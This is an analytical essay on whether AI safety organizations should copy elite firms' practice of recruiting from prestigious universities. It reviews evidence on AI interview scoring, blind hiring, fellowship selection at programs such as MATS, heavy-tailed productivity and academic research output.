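In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, a working paper from Monash University, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) removed the résumé screen. They advertised real jobs for programmers, web designers and content creators in the United States and received 3,296 applications. They randomly assigned most applicants to record audio or video answers to five standard questions, and a small group to a live online interview. The rest formed a control group and only had to click a link to confirm their interest.

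Professional recruiters and a widely used commercial AI tool each scored the recorded interviews of 1,019 people. The tool used only transcripts, so appearance and voice could not affect its scores directly. About a year later, the researchers checked the applicants' career progress on LinkedIn. The table shows how many percentage points more likely each outcome was for a person who scored one standard deviation higher.

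| Outcome after about a year | AI score | Recruiters' score |
|---|---|---|
| Has a new job or role | 7 | 4 |
| Found work, if previously unemployed | 8 | 1 |
| Has a senior job title | 6 | −1 |

The AI tool's scores predicted the outcomes better than the recruiters' scores did, but only weakly. They explained about 2 percent of the variation in who had a new job or role, and for the first two outcomes the difference between the tool's scores and the recruiters' was not statistically significant by the usual standard. The outcomes are also weak measures of ability. A senior title may date from before the application, and finding a job shows only that some employer wanted the person. More than 60 percent of Fortune 100 companies used the interview platform that supplied the tool. If the applicants' later employers also used the tool, its scores would partly predict hiring decisions made with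 the same tool.

Recruiters seemed to form an opinion early and keep it. Their scores for the first answer correlated above 0.8 with their scores for each later answer, compared with about 0.5 for the AI tool. An employer could reduce this problem without AI by having different people score different answers.

The experiment also showed that asking for a recorded interview made applicants more likely to drop out. In the control group, 85 percent of applicants confirmed their interest, and 68 percent of those invited to a live interview attended, but only 40 percent completed a recorded interview. Even among applicants with résumé scores in the top tenth, 92 percent continued in the control group but only 44 percent completed a recorded interview. In a separate survey experiment, people thought recorded interviews were less fair and assumed that the employer had invited more competitors. An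 employer that uses recorded interviews to reach more universities may therefore lose many of the people it hoped to find.

### British employers that hid grades and university names

Several British firms have changed their rules for all applicants, without a randomized comparison, and most of the evidence on the results comes from their own announcements. In 2015 the accounting firm EY said it would stop requiring minimum school and degree grades and rely more on its own tests. It said its analysis had found no evidence that success in higher education predicted success in later professional qualifications. But the trainees it had data on had presumably met the old minimum, so range restriction could have hidden a relationship. Van Iddekinge and colleagues' correlation of 0.34 between grades and performance in training also suggests there is one.

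Deloitte announced in the same year that it would hide university names from interviewers. The law firm Clifford Chance had already done this for its final interviews, and said its next intake of about 100 trainees came from 41 institutions, almost 30 percent more than the year before. The increase could also reflect a change in who applied. None of these announcements included information on how well the people whom the old rules would have excluded did their jobs.

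Published research doesn't fill this gap. Bridge Group's comparisons of British trainees include only people firms had hired, so they can't show the effect of removing a threshold. *Effects of Blind Hiring Processes* (Boring, Coffman and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment with a simulated job market, in which hiding gender and age drew more applicants who did not fit the stereotype for a coding task. Hiding university names might similarly encourage applicants from lesser-known universities, but the experiment did not test this.

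### From passing interviews to doing the job

The studies by Cowgill and by Li and colleagues mostly measured whether candidates satisfied the hiring firm's interviewers. If those interviewers reward polish or similarity to themselves, as Rivera's did, an algorithm trained on their decisions will learn to find people who interview well. Li and colleagues had performance ratings and promotion records for a small number of hires. Their algorithms' scores seemed to predict both better than a model of the recruiters' choices did, but the sample was too small to be conclusive.

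Trials rarely measure how well hires perform because that takes many more people than comparing interview pass rates. A firm would need about 175 hires in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a performance difference of 0.3 standard deviations. At the pass and acceptance rates in Cowgill's trial, it would have to interview about 540 people whom recruiters would have rejected. About 165 interviews in each group would be enough to detect a difference between interview pass rates of 37 and 23 percent.

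Résumés have also changed since Li's team and Cowgill collected their data. Researchers at Columbia Business School, including Cowgill, found that generative AI reduces evaluators' ability to tell skilled candidates from less skilled ones by 4 to 9 percent. An algorithm trained on the wording of older résumés could lose accuracy for the same reason.

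## How AI safety organizations recruit and select

AI safety organizations clearly favor prestigious universities when recruiting students. There is much less evidence that they favor graduates of those universities when selecting applicants. An organization can start a student group at Duke and still judge a Duke student's application like anyone else's, or it can advertise everywhere and then prefer Duke graduates. People enter the field mainly through student groups, through fellowships that pair a beginner with an experienced researcher for a few months, and through ordinary job applications.

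### Student groups

Kairos, a nonprofit founded in 2024, gives money and mentors to students who run AI safety groups at their universities. Its Pathfinder program has grown from 15 student organizers a semester to more than 100. Kairos (2026) announced $50 million in support over two years from Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work. It also plans to help start new groups "at top universities."

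The AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which Kairos funds, has the closest thing to a consulting firm's list of target schools. In July 2026, its *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders* reported that only 37 of the top 100 American universities had an AI safety group. The initiative named 36 priority schools where it hopes to find founders. Harvard, MIT and Berkeley are not on the list because they already have groups, which the initiative counts among the field's strongest sources of talent.

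The 36 include Duke, Pennsylvania and Williams, as well as Penn State, which Bain passed over in Weinstein's data, and Howard, one of the historically Black colleges that Google once ranked as "long tail." These 36 and the 37 universities that have groups total 73 campuses, more than three times as many as the average firm in Weinstein's study visited. The initiative also accepts leads from schools not on its list. Pathfinder supported 65 organizers at 51 universities in 11 countries in fall 2025, according to Kairos.

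A student who joins a university group gets courses, contacts and perhaps a reference, but membership doesn't get her an interview slot the way attending a target school does at a consulting firm. She applies to the same programs as everyone else. The initiative justifies its focus on groups with a 2023 survey of people working on catastrophic risks, in which university groups were the most common influence on their careers. The survey covered only people who had entered the field, so it doesn't measure how many able students at universities without groups would have entered it if they had had one.

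Kairos has two further reasons for its approach. It believes its most promising participants now begin doing useful work within five to nine months, rather than the one to three years it estimated earlier, which matters to people who expect AI to advance quickly. It also assumes "heavy-tailed returns to talent," meaning that a few people will do a large share of the valuable work. But it picks out those people from among its participants, for example the top tenth of its research program.

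Some outreach does not go through universities. Praxis, a two-day event, used competition results to find the best debaters of the past decade and invited them directly. In June, Dhan (2026) advertised MATS, one of the best-known fellowships, on an open mailing list for researchers in discrete mathematics and algorithms.

### Fellowships

Fellowships are the usual way into technical research. Zurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete one in 2026 and reports acceptance rates below 3 percent at many programs. Those rates come from Zurek's own research, which was unpublished at the time.

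Two of the largest programs accept a higher share of applicants. MATS offered places to 126 of 2,203 applicants (5.7 percent) in summer 2026, according to its *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026). SPAR, a part-time remote program run by Kairos, received 6,000 applications for its latest round and expected to accept well over 500 people, or at least 8 percent. So even if many programs accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants, a large share of fellows can come from programs that accept more. Applicants also improve their odds by applying widely. Someone who applied to seven programs that each accepted 3 percent would have a 19 percent chance of getting at least one place, if the decisions were independent.

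It is unclear whether fellowships have become harder to get into. *Should I apply to a 3.5% acceptance rate fellowship?* offers a rough guess that acceptance rates stayed level for about two years because programs grew with demand. Pivotal, for example, grew from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025. But SPAR's acceptance rate seems to have fallen by about half since fall 2025, when it was around 18 percent. Zurek also found that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, so a shortage of places is not the only reason for rejections.

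*2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (yeedrag, 2025) is one applicant's log of seven applications, which took about 60 hours in total. The table shows five of them. Astra is based at Constellation, a research center in Berkeley, and ERA and LASR are British programs.

| Program | References | Tests and interviews | Hours spent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPAR | None | Essays for each project, short interviews | 9 | Accepted |
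| MATS | Two | Essays for each mentor, coding test, work test | 22 | Rejected |
| Astra | Two | Coding test, five-hour research task, work tests, interview | 17.5 | Accepted |
| ERA | Two, after the first round | Recorded answers, one-hour interview | 3.5 | Accepted |
| LASR | None | Machine learning test, final interview | 4 | Withdrew before the interview |

In Astra's research task, applicants get a topic and have five hours to form hypotheses, run experiments and prepare a presentation. The task is much closer to the job than anything Rivera saw at banks or law firms. Yeedrag had a perfect score on the coding test that MATS and Astra share, but only Astra made an offer. That is one person's experience, but it fits Zurek's observation that similar programs can look for different people.

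The programs' stated policies are the opposite of the elite firms'. Anthropic tells fellowship applicants that it cares much more about their ability to do research than about credentials, and it does not require a PhD, prior machine learning experience or publications. MATS (2026) says it looks for talent "that traditional pipelines might overlook." But Google's recruiters kept ranking universities despite Bock's criticism, so it is worth checking whether the programs follow their stated policies.

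### How MATS chooses

MATS has published unusually detailed data on its selection. In summer 2026, a language model first removed applicants who clearly fell below a minimum standard, then scored the rest. About three-quarters of applicants chose the track for experimental research, where the formula was:

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

MATS first multiplied each applicant's research rating by 1 if their experience was directly relevant, 0.85 if it was in a neighboring area and 0.6 if it was distant. An applicant rated 9 out of 10 for research in a distant field would therefore get a research score of 5.4, lower than an applicant rated 6 for research on AI safety.

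Across all tracks, 804 people reached the mentors, who set their own interviews and work tests and then ranked the applicants they wanted. MATS leaves this decision to mentors because its staff are not experts in every branch of the field. It calls the system a "chain of trust," in which advisors choose mentors and mentors choose fellows.

The formula gives no points for a university's name, but a language model might still rate the same research more highly if the applicant had done it at Stanford. MATS partly blinded the review, according to its *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* (2026), but this would prevent the problem only if the blinding hid the applicant's university.

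An applicant's contacts seem to matter. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* (2026) reports that mentors ranked 19.6 percent of applicants who had a referee from an AI safety organization, compared with 7.2 percent of other applicants. The gap overstates the effect of the reference itself, because people with such referees have usually done relevant work, and applicants rejected early often had not supplied references. Even so, 140 of the 189 people whom mentors ranked had no such referee, so MATS is much more open to outsiders than a firm that ignores online applicants unless an insider vouches for them.

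MATS also checked whether its selection methods find people who do good work (MATS, 2026). In three cohorts, applicants with higher scores on a standard coding test were more likely to get in, but among those admitted, the scores had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings. Range restriction could explain some of this. Yeedrag reports that the average applicant scored 540 out of 600, so the scores of those admitted had little room to differ. The analysis recommended dropping the test or giving it less weight. For winter 2027, MATS still included a three-to-five-hour coding assessment in its experimental track, along with an assessment of research taste.

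In summer 2026, MATS also sent mentors 14 people outside its usual ranking because of their coding scores. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* (2026) compares them with the 14 lowest-scoring people who had advanced in the normal way. Mentors ranked five of the people chosen for their coding scores and none of the others. This is close to a comparison of marginal candidates, which most employers never make. But it shows only whom the mentors wanted, and mentors in earlier cohorts had favored high coding scores without getting better fellows.

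Taken together, the application data predicted little of how mentors rated fellows. In MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* (2026), the data explained 8, 34 and 26 percent of the variation in ratings in three cohorts of 55 to 67 people. With groups that small and up to nine measures, chance alone would explain roughly 9 to 17 percent. The measures included applicants' level of education but not their university, so the analysis cannot show whether graduates of prestigious universities made better fellows.

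### Direct hiring

For many employers, a fellowship is also a long job trial. More than 35 percent of fellows in Anthropic's past cohorts joined the company full-time after a four-month project during which its researchers could watch them work. MATS reports that 75 percent of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security.

Other employers help choose fellows. When yeedrag applied to Astra, the nonprofit Redwood Research and the British government's AI Security Institute each set an essay as a work test. Such essays might ask for an opinion on a research agenda or for new research questions. Google DeepMind held a 30-minute interview with a programming problem and questions about a research proposal in the application. These methods are only indirect evidence of how the same organizations hire for permanent jobs.

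Jobs in government and policy can have formal requirements that fellowships lack. Zurek lists citizenship, security clearance, a degree in law or policy, and residence in a capital such as Washington or Brussels. Together these requirements greatly reduce the number of people who can apply, though none of them is about a university's prestige.

Coefficient Giving has hired some of its grantmakers early in their careers. Julian Hazell, formerly a grantmaker there, took the job straight after graduate school. A grantmaker at an unnamed organization gave Zurek several reasons for hiring young people. Moving senior researchers into grantmaking takes them away from research the field badly needs. Experienced people from outside often don't share the organization's aims, while a young person who does can learn the job. People who have worked in political advocacy rarely find out which of their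 efforts succeeded, so they learn less from their experience than it seems. The grantmaker had also started young, and may have been defending their own route, as some of Rivera's evaluators did.

Personal connections seem to matter most for jobs outside research. Fellowships mostly select for research skills, so good managers and event organizers have few programs where they can prove themselves. Zurek thinks connections are the most promising way in for such people. Kairos is now testing Talent Commons, a database where organizations can share what they know about applicants and past participants who consent to it. *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety* similarly proposes that fellowships write letters of recommendation for strong candidates they reject. Both ideas would save reviewers time and help able people whom a single program had no room for, but they would also spread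 one program's misjudgments to others.

### The mid-career complaint

The AI safety field often turns away experienced professionals whose skills it says it needs. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* attributes this to fellowships designed for beginners, which would require someone with an established career to quit, take a large pay cut and spend about three months in a program with no job guaranteed at the end. The post argues that such people could learn enough about AI safety from a week of reading and a weekend workshop, and that their track records make them easy to find and judge.

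Applicants also complain about hiring rounds that last for months, rejections without reasons, and interviewers who don't know the applicant's profession. Some say that questions meant to test commitment test whether they know the community's vocabulary and have attended its events.

Recruiters have different complaints. According to Zurek, reviewers at programs with thousands of applicants can spend very little time on each, and most distrust AI tools for reading résumés, although MATS relied on one. Some recruiters meet candidates who can't discuss the experience on their résumés. Jobs outside research attract hundreds of applications, but employers find that almost none meet their standard. Zurek says that employers filling senior operations jobs mostly have to choose between committed people with little experience and experienced people with little commitment.

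One reader of the proposal replied that the obstacles may be useful because they filter for people who are really committed, and doubted that organizers could identify them before a workshop. The reader conceded that family responsibilities can stop even a committed person. When a test requires people to give up a salary for months, passing it also depends partly on their savings.

What these organizations call alignment or commitment differs from the cultural fit that Rivera studied, such as a shared love of squash. Belief in an organization's purpose is closer to the work values that can improve performance and retention. But agreement can be too narrow a test. In summer 2026, MATS asked applicants to rank a set of AI risks and scored how closely their order matched a reference order (MATS, *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, 2026). An applicant who had thought hard about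 the risks and disagreed with the reference order would lose points.

Preferring people already familiar with the field can also indirectly favor certain universities. Students learn the field's vocabulary, meet possible referees and start relevant projects partly through campus groups, and supporters of those groups have concentrated on highly ranked universities. A reviewer who doesn't look at where applicants studied could still choose more people from those universities.

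### Where their people studied

The most direct figure on universities comes from the *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which found that 61 percent of respondents had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities. The survey covered a wider group than AI safety. Its respondents were connected with effective altruism and longtermism, movements concerned with doing the most good and with the long-term future. AI safety overlaps with both but has grown and changed since then. Oxford probably raised the figure, because it housed two research institutes where many respondents worked or studied.

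Newer data mostly cover degree level. In the MATS cohort before summer 2026, the highest qualification was a bachelor's degree for 35 percent of applicants, a master's for 36 percent and a doctorate for 28 percent, according to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026). The counts of Stanford and Berkeley graduates at OpenAI and Anthropic cover whole companies, so they are little evidence about the safety teams.

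Someone could fill part of this gap fairly easily. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* draws on the LinkedIn profiles of more than 600 former fellows, and such profiles normally list universities. But even if 60 percent of the fellows had attended a top-15 university, that would not prove that fellowships favor prestige, because 60 percent of applicants might have too. To test for such a preference, a program would have to compare acceptance rates for applicants from different universities who had similar test scores and research experience.

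## Whether the firms' example supports elite recruiting in AI safety

The argument for copying the elite firms is that these successful firms recruit at a short list of prestigious universities because doing so finds better people. On this view, AI safety organizations should recruit the same way, since they also need exceptional people and can't assess everyone. A defender can add that these firms have competed with each other for decades and would have dropped an expensive method that didn't work.

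### What the firms' success can prove

The firms recruit this way and are successful, but the method may have little to do with their success. Nearly all their rivals recruit at the same universities, so the method can't explain why one firm does better than another. Competition would eliminate a bad method only if firms could tell it was bad, and a firm that interviews at only a few universities doesn't know which good candidates it is missing at the rest.

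Some successful companies recruit more widely. At 15 large technology companies, only about a third of entry-level engineers came from the 30 colleges that supplied the most. Programming is closer to most AI safety research than banking is, so if a company's success justifies its hiring method, the technology companies' example supports recruiting from a wider range of colleges.

It is also doubtful that firms keep short lists of universities because elite graduates do better work. In Weinstein's model, a short list benefits the firm even if able graduates of every university are equally productive, because it saves interviewers' time. Student consultants and fund managers from more prestigious universities performed somewhat better, so firms are probably right that these graduates are better on average. But that doesn't show that knowing an applicant's university helps an employer much once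 it has tested the applicant. The firms' example therefore supports a narrower rule, that an employer should look where able candidates are common if its interviews are expensive and it has no good, cheap test.

### How the two settings compare

AI safety organizations share some of the firms' reasons for recruiting at elite universities, but not most of them.

| Reason for the firms' choice | Elite firms | AI safety organizations |
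|---|---|---|
| Clients pay for prestige | Yes | Rarely in research, sometimes in policy and fundraising |
| Yearly classes trained from scratch | Yes | Partly in fellowships, rarely in permanent jobs |
| Salaries that win bidding contests | Yes | Not at most nonprofits |
| Costly staff time | Yes | Yes, but often with a cheap first test |
| Small loss from a missed candidate | Usually | Perhaps not in research |

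Safety researchers have no clients to impress, and other researchers can check their experiments. The best counterargument is that funders and officials also judge people by their credentials. In *What's the justification for EA being so elitist?*, a forum discussion started by Pinsent (2023), one participant says funders rely on credentials more than they would like because they lack the time and knowledge to judge every proposal. This is plausible, since *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* puts the number of AI safety grantmakers worldwide at 30 to 60. A degree from a famous university may therefore help someone who raises money or briefs legislators, but this is no reason to require one from researchers.

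Fellowships resemble the firms' yearly classes because they take in groups of beginners on a fixed calendar, but a fellow gets a few months with a mentor rather than the years of supervised work a new consultant gets. Most permanent jobs at safety organizations are even less like the firms' model because the employer needs someone who can contribute quickly. An applicant's existing skills therefore matter more than her general promise, and an employer can test those skills directly.

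Most safety nonprofits can't outbid a bank or a technology company, so in Board and his coauthors' model they would choose from the people those employers didn't hire. But some people care about more than pay. In the discussion Pinsent started, an employee of a biosecurity organization says several of its best performers took "dramatic pay cuts" to join. A safety organization might therefore attract excellent students on a campus full of bank recruiters, but it would face less competition for them on a campus the banks ignore.

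AI safety organizations most resemble the firms in having scarce staff time, since every hour a senior researcher spends interviewing is taken from research or mentoring. But many programs, including MATS, already reduce the number of people their experts have to assess by starting with tests that take little staff time.

Safety organizations also differ from the firms in sharing a goal. A bank gains when it takes a good candidate from another bank, but the safety field gains little when one organization hires someone who would otherwise have joined another. It gains much more from a person who would otherwise have worked on something else. This gives funders a reason to look for people whom nobody else is recruiting into the field. But the same reasoning could justify recruiting at Harvard, where many able students would otherwise go into finance or consulting.

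### If a few people produce most of the value

Supporters of elite recruiting can argue that AI safety has even more reason than the firms to insist on the best people. In some fields, output is heavy-tailed, meaning a few people produce a large share of it. The career advice organization 80,000 Hours reviewed the evidence with a researcher from Coefficient Giving. Its *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021) reports that the top tenth of workers produce about a quarter of the output in many ordinary jobs. For measures such as scientific citations, book sales and startup profits, the top tenth account for between a third and nearly all of the total. Daniel and Todd's *How much does performance differ between people?* finds that the top 0.5 percent of companies funded by the startup investor Y Combinator hold more than two-thirds of the total market value.

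Heavy tails can arise when success depends on several things going right, because modest differences in skill at each step compound into large differences in output. Suppose that a research project has ten steps and fails if any one of them goes wrong. A person who gets each step right 90 percent of the time will complete 35 percent of such projects, while someone who gets each step right 99 percent of the time will complete 90 percent.

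But a heavy tail can also come from luck. As 80,000 Hours points out, a lottery has extremely unequal results even though every ticket has the same chance. Papers can also gain citations because they are already famous. An employer benefits from a heavy tail only if it can predict who will be in it. 80,000 Hours finds the clearest evidence of such prediction in science, where high school scores in the International Mathematical Olympiad predict later publications. Zhukov, Tsiamyrtzis and Pavlidis (2026), in *On the nature of human performance in competitive endeavors*, study fields including the competition for American research grants. They note that heavy-tailed success is common, but that it is unclear when it reflects accumulated skill and when runaway dominance.

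The case for elite recruiting also depends on the work. In a reply to Pinsent, the philosopher Richard Chappell distinguishes problems that enough competent people can solve by ordinary research from problems that need a rare insight, where he thinks one outstanding person can be worth more than many good ones. Pinsent doubts that this applies to most research, operations and grantmaking jobs. AI safety includes both kinds of problem, so the case is probably stronger when hiring someone to set a research agenda than when hiring someone to run standard evaluations.

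Even if a few people produce most of the value, they need not be at elite universities. Suppose ability follows a bell curve with the same spread among students at listed universities and students elsewhere, but listed students average half a standard deviation higher. An organization wants people at least three standard deviations above the average of the students elsewhere. About 0.62 percent of listed students and 0.135 percent of the others meet that threshold, so a listed student is about 4.6 times as likely to meet it.

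Now suppose there are 50 times as many students elsewhere. Out of every 10,000 listed students, 62 clear the bar, and out of the corresponding 500,000 students elsewhere, 675 do. So about 92 percent of the exceptional people are outside the listed universities. The table shows how the result changes with the gap between the averages and the height of the bar, both in standard deviations.

| Gap between averages | Height of the bar | Listed student's chance, relative to others | Share of exceptional people elsewhere |
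|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.9 times | 96% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 4.6 times | 92% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 7.3 times | 87% |
| 1 | 1 | 3.2 times | 94% |
| 1 | 3 | 17 times | 75% |
| 1 | 4 | 43 times | 54% |

Supporters of elite recruiting can use these figures to argue that a student from a listed university is 4.6 or even 17 times as likely to be exceptional, and that this advantage grows as the bar for being exceptional rises. Critics can answer from the same figures that an organization that looks only at listed universities will miss most of the exceptional people.

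### How screening cost settles it

If applicants are typical of their universities and the gap between listed and other universities is half a deviation, an organization would have to assess about 161 listed students or 741 others to find one person above the three-deviation bar. If finding that person is worth $1 million to the organization, it can justify spending up to about $6,200 per assessment at listed universities and $1,350 elsewhere. Searching only the listed universities is therefore worthwhile at Weinstein's estimate of $4,500 for finance and consulting firms in the eastern United States, while searching everywhere is worthwhile if an assessment costs $500.

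Because exceptional people are so rare, a cheap first test would have to be very accurate to make the wider search affordable. Suppose a test passes 90 percent of exceptional people and 1 percent of everyone else. About 36 percent of the students who pass at listed universities will be exceptional, compared with 11 percent of those who pass elsewhere. The organization would need roughly three full assessments to find an exceptional person at a listed university, and nine elsewhere. Few hiring tests are this accurate, and a less accurate one would leave the listed universities with a larger advantage.

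Interest in the work also matters, and it may vary by university. In the comments on *Should EA shift away a bit from elite universities*, a former organizer at the University of Mississippi describes spending five to ten hours a week on a new effective altruism group. The organizer put up fliers, spoke to classes totaling 150 to 200 students and offered free pizza, but couldn't find a co-organizer or keep attendance up into a second semester. The organizer guessed that the proportion of interested students is 5 to 20 times as large at prestigious universities as at most middle-tier ones.

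If that guess applied to AI safety, the pool of interested students elsewhere would be only 2.5 to 10 times the size of the listed pool, not 50 times. With a gap of half a standard deviation and a bar of three standard deviations, between 35 and 68 percent of the exceptional and interested people would be elsewhere. This is a good argument for giving elite campuses priority in outreach. But the guess comes from one person's experience in about 2019, and the pandemic interrupted the group's second semester. And interest may be higher at prestigious universities partly because organizers have recruited there for years.

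The psychologist Geoffrey Miller, who has taught a course on effective altruism at a large American state university, told Pinsent that only three to five of his roughly 80 students would be competitive for research jobs in the movement or good at explaining its ideas to the public. He concluded that selecting for high intelligence is mostly justified, but that organizations should search beyond the most elite universities. He pointed out that the University of Texas at Austin has about 41,000 undergraduates and Harvard about 7,000. If 5 percent of the Texas students were suitable, 29 percent of Harvard's would have to be suitable for Harvard to have as many.

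80,000 Hours recommends that employers in heavy-tailed fields invest a great deal in both advertising and selection, whereas recruiting from a short list of schools lets an employer spend less on both.

### Prestige and research output

Academic research is a closer precedent for AI safety than consulting, and universities also prefer prestigious degrees when they hire. According to Clauset (2015), 18 universities trained half of the computer science professors in the United States and Canada. Across all fields, 80 percent of American academics trained at 20 percent of the universities, according to the American Physical Society (APS). These figures don't measure whether the people hired do better research.

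*The Research Productivity of New PhDs in Economics* (Conley and Onder, 2014) calls the rank of an economics doctoral department a "surprisingly poor prediction" of research success. They studied people who graduated between 1986 and 2000, and converted each person's publications into equivalent papers in the *American Economic Review*, a leading journal. Six years after graduating, the median graduate of the top ten departments had published the equivalent of less than 0.03 of a paper. Graduates at the 85th percentile of Carnegie Mellon's program outperformed those at the same percentile from Chicago, Pennsylvania, Stanford and Berkeley.

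Sundstrom (2014), in *Surprisingly high non-success?*, objects that this measure is much too harsh. An article in the best journal in Sundstrom's own field, economic history, counts for about 5 percent as much as an *American Economic Review* paper, and less if it has coauthors. The measure also treats people who chose to work outside universities as failures. These are good reasons to distrust the tiny median, but they weaken the comparison between departments less, since the same rules apply to all of them. However, among many departments, at least one lower-ranked program would probably look impressive by chance.

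Conley and Onder also found that prestige matters somewhat. In a passage Niepelt quotes in *Research Productivity of Economics PhDs*, they write that lower-ranked departments produce stars "with some regularity," but less often than higher-ranked ones. The bell-curve example shows the same pattern.

*Dissertation Paths* (Angrist and Diederichs, 2024), a newer study with a more generous measure of publication, followed about 5,700 people who earned doctorates in economics and related fields at eight elite universities between 1994 and 2017. Even with that measure, only about half published anything in 137 leading journals within six years. But graduates of these universities wrote roughly half of the articles in the six top journals in 2020, so an employer that avoided them would miss a lot of talent.

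Success was hard to predict even within this group. The best models explained no more than 14 percent of the variation in how much graduates published, even though they used information an admissions committee wouldn't have, such as who supervised the dissertation. That is a correlation of about 0.37, which is respectable for a hiring method but far too low to pick out future stars reliably. The strongest predictor was a record of doing the work, in this case having published before finishing the doctorate.

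Angrist and Diederichs also found that when an economics program had a larger class, each additional student added 1.4 to 1.6 papers in the leading journals, about the same as the average student. If admissions committees could rank applicants accurately, the additional students should have been weaker. MIT's economics department accepted 3 percent of its applicants in 2024, a rate similar to those of the more selective AI safety fellowships, so the fellowships may also be rejecting people who would do as well as those they accept. But larger classes might work less well in the fellowships, because AI safety mentors are scarce, while the economics departments seemed to have ample capacity to supervise more students.

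In *Productivity, prominence, and the effects of academic environment*, Way, Morgan and colleagues (2019) tried to separate the effect of a prestigious doctorate from that of a prestigious workplace. They compared pairs of professors, drawn from 2,453 in computer science, over their first five years in the job.

| Pair of professors | Difference in papers | Difference in citations |
|---|---|---|
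| Similar workplaces, one with a more prestigious doctorate | No significant difference | 301 more |
| Similar doctorates, one with a more prestigious workplace | 5.1 more | 344 more |

Where professors worked, rather than where they had trained, predicted how much they published. Prestigious training was still linked to more citations, which could be because the papers were better or just because researchers pay more attention to people from famous departments.

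These results cover only people who became professors, so they could hide a difference among applicants if those with less prestigious doctorates had to meet a higher bar to be hired. The study is therefore good evidence that an employer can ignore the prestige of a candidate's doctorate when the candidate already has a strong research record, but much weaker evidence about students who have no record yet. According to a comment on *On Elitism in EA*, a university's name is most useful for entry-level jobs because employers know little else about the applicants.

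Prestigious workplaces give people an advantage partly by supplying more help. *Labor advantages drive the greater productivity of faculty at elite universities* (Zhang, Wapman and colleagues, 2022) studied 78,802 professors at 262 American universities. In fields where professors publish with their research groups, the most prestigious tenth of institutions had on average 4.2 times as many funded students and postdoctoral researchers per professor as the least prestigious tenth. Individual group members published hardly more at prestigious universities than elsewhere. A safety organization that hires a professor away from Stanford doesn't get the research group, so it may not get the same output.

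More recent research also links professors' output to their institution. In the United States, professors who trained abroad write more papers that rank among the most-cited 1 percent than other professors do. *Foreign-trained faculty and the collaborative organization of high-impact U.S. science* (2026) finds that 96 percent of this gap disappears when professors are compared within the same institution, field, rank and year. This does not prove that the workplace causes the success, because leading institutions may also be good at choosing people. *The European research elite* (2025), which covers 11 countries, finds that institutional factors explain little about who becomes a top performer, and suggests that some people have an unusual inner drive wherever they work. Both findings could be true if drive determines who does well but how much they can produce depends on their resources.

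### Shared purpose as a kind of fit

Safety organizations have a better reason than banks to care about fit, if fit means agreement with the organization's purpose. Much of a researcher's work is hard for a manager to check, so it matters whether she would report a result that embarrasses her team. People who believe in the work may also accept lower pay and stay longer. Banks need shared purpose less because they can reward people for the fees they bring in.

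Commitment is hard to measure. An applicant who has spent two years in a campus group will sound more committed than one who has just discovered the field, regardless of how either would act under pressure. Prestige can also attract the wrong people. Binder's interviewees at Harvard and Stanford competed for consulting jobs largely because their classmates did, and a fellowship that accepts 3 percent of applicants could attract people for the same reason. One participant in the discussion Pinsent started worries that elite universities select for people who are good at meeting well-defined requirements to gain status. The participant offers little evidence beyond an essay by a former Yale professor, but an organization that wants people to challenge its assumptions should take the possibility seriously.

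Few candidates for senior jobs have both experience and commitment, so the level of commitment an organization requires should depend on the job. An accountant needs to be honest and competent, while a grantmaker who chooses which risks to work on needs to understand and share the organization's aims.

### Research skills when AI agents do the experiments

AI agents can now do much of the coding and routine experimental work that beginners used to do. People still have to choose a worthwhile question, notice when an agent has misunderstood it, and decide whether to believe the result. Good research judgment is therefore becoming a stronger reason to hire someone, relative to fast coding.

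Employers seem to be responding by looking for more senior people. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes interviews in which hiring managers said they needed people who could contribute without much supervision, and adds that recent AI developments are moving demand further toward experienced researchers. This evidence is a second-hand summary of what managers say they want, and it does not show who performs best with AI agents.

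If the shift continues, university prestige should matter less in hiring, because experienced candidates have work that an employer can read. It could matter more for the remaining junior jobs, which would be harder to get. But a university's name mainly reflects what a person had achieved by about 17, and it is unclear how well that predicts judgment about research. Agents might also reduce the advantage of large university groups, if researchers elsewhere can use them in place of students and postdocs and can afford the computing.

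### Practical lessons

The evidence supports some changes in hiring much better than others, and little of it comes from AI safety organizations.

Sackett's reanalysis strongly supports structured interviews, though they have to be well designed. An organization should decide what the job requires before it writes the questions, and have interviewers score the answers independently before discussing them. For a research job, an interviewer could describe a surprising experimental result and ask what the candidate would check first.

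Moderate evidence supports testing applicants early and cheaply. Work samples predict performance in many jobs, but MATS's experience with coding scores suggests that a program can also learn very little from a cheap test. A better test for a job that involves using AI agents would let applicants use them too. An organization could give every applicant the same agent-written report of a flawed experiment and grade how well they find the flaws. The test should be short, because long unpaid tasks discourage people with jobs or children.

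Organizations should also separate outreach from selection. The evidence for this is again moderate. Visiting a campus takes staff time, so it makes sense to start groups and hold events where many students are likely to be able and interested. Reading another application takes far less time, so applicants from unvisited universities should get the same first test as everyone else. Reviewers can score the test before seeing the university's name. Google's experience with ranking universities suggests that organizations need to enforce the separation between outreach and selection. The evidence supports each half of this advice but includes no trial of the two together.

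The evidence for defining fit by work values is weaker, because Chatman's findings on accounting firms may not apply to safety organizations. Safety organizations can at least write down which values the work requires, such as reporting failed experiments and protecting confidential information, and ask candidates what they have done when acting on those values was against their own interests. Agreement with the staff's forecasts about AI should not count as fit, because an organization that studies uncertain risks needs people who will question its forecasts.

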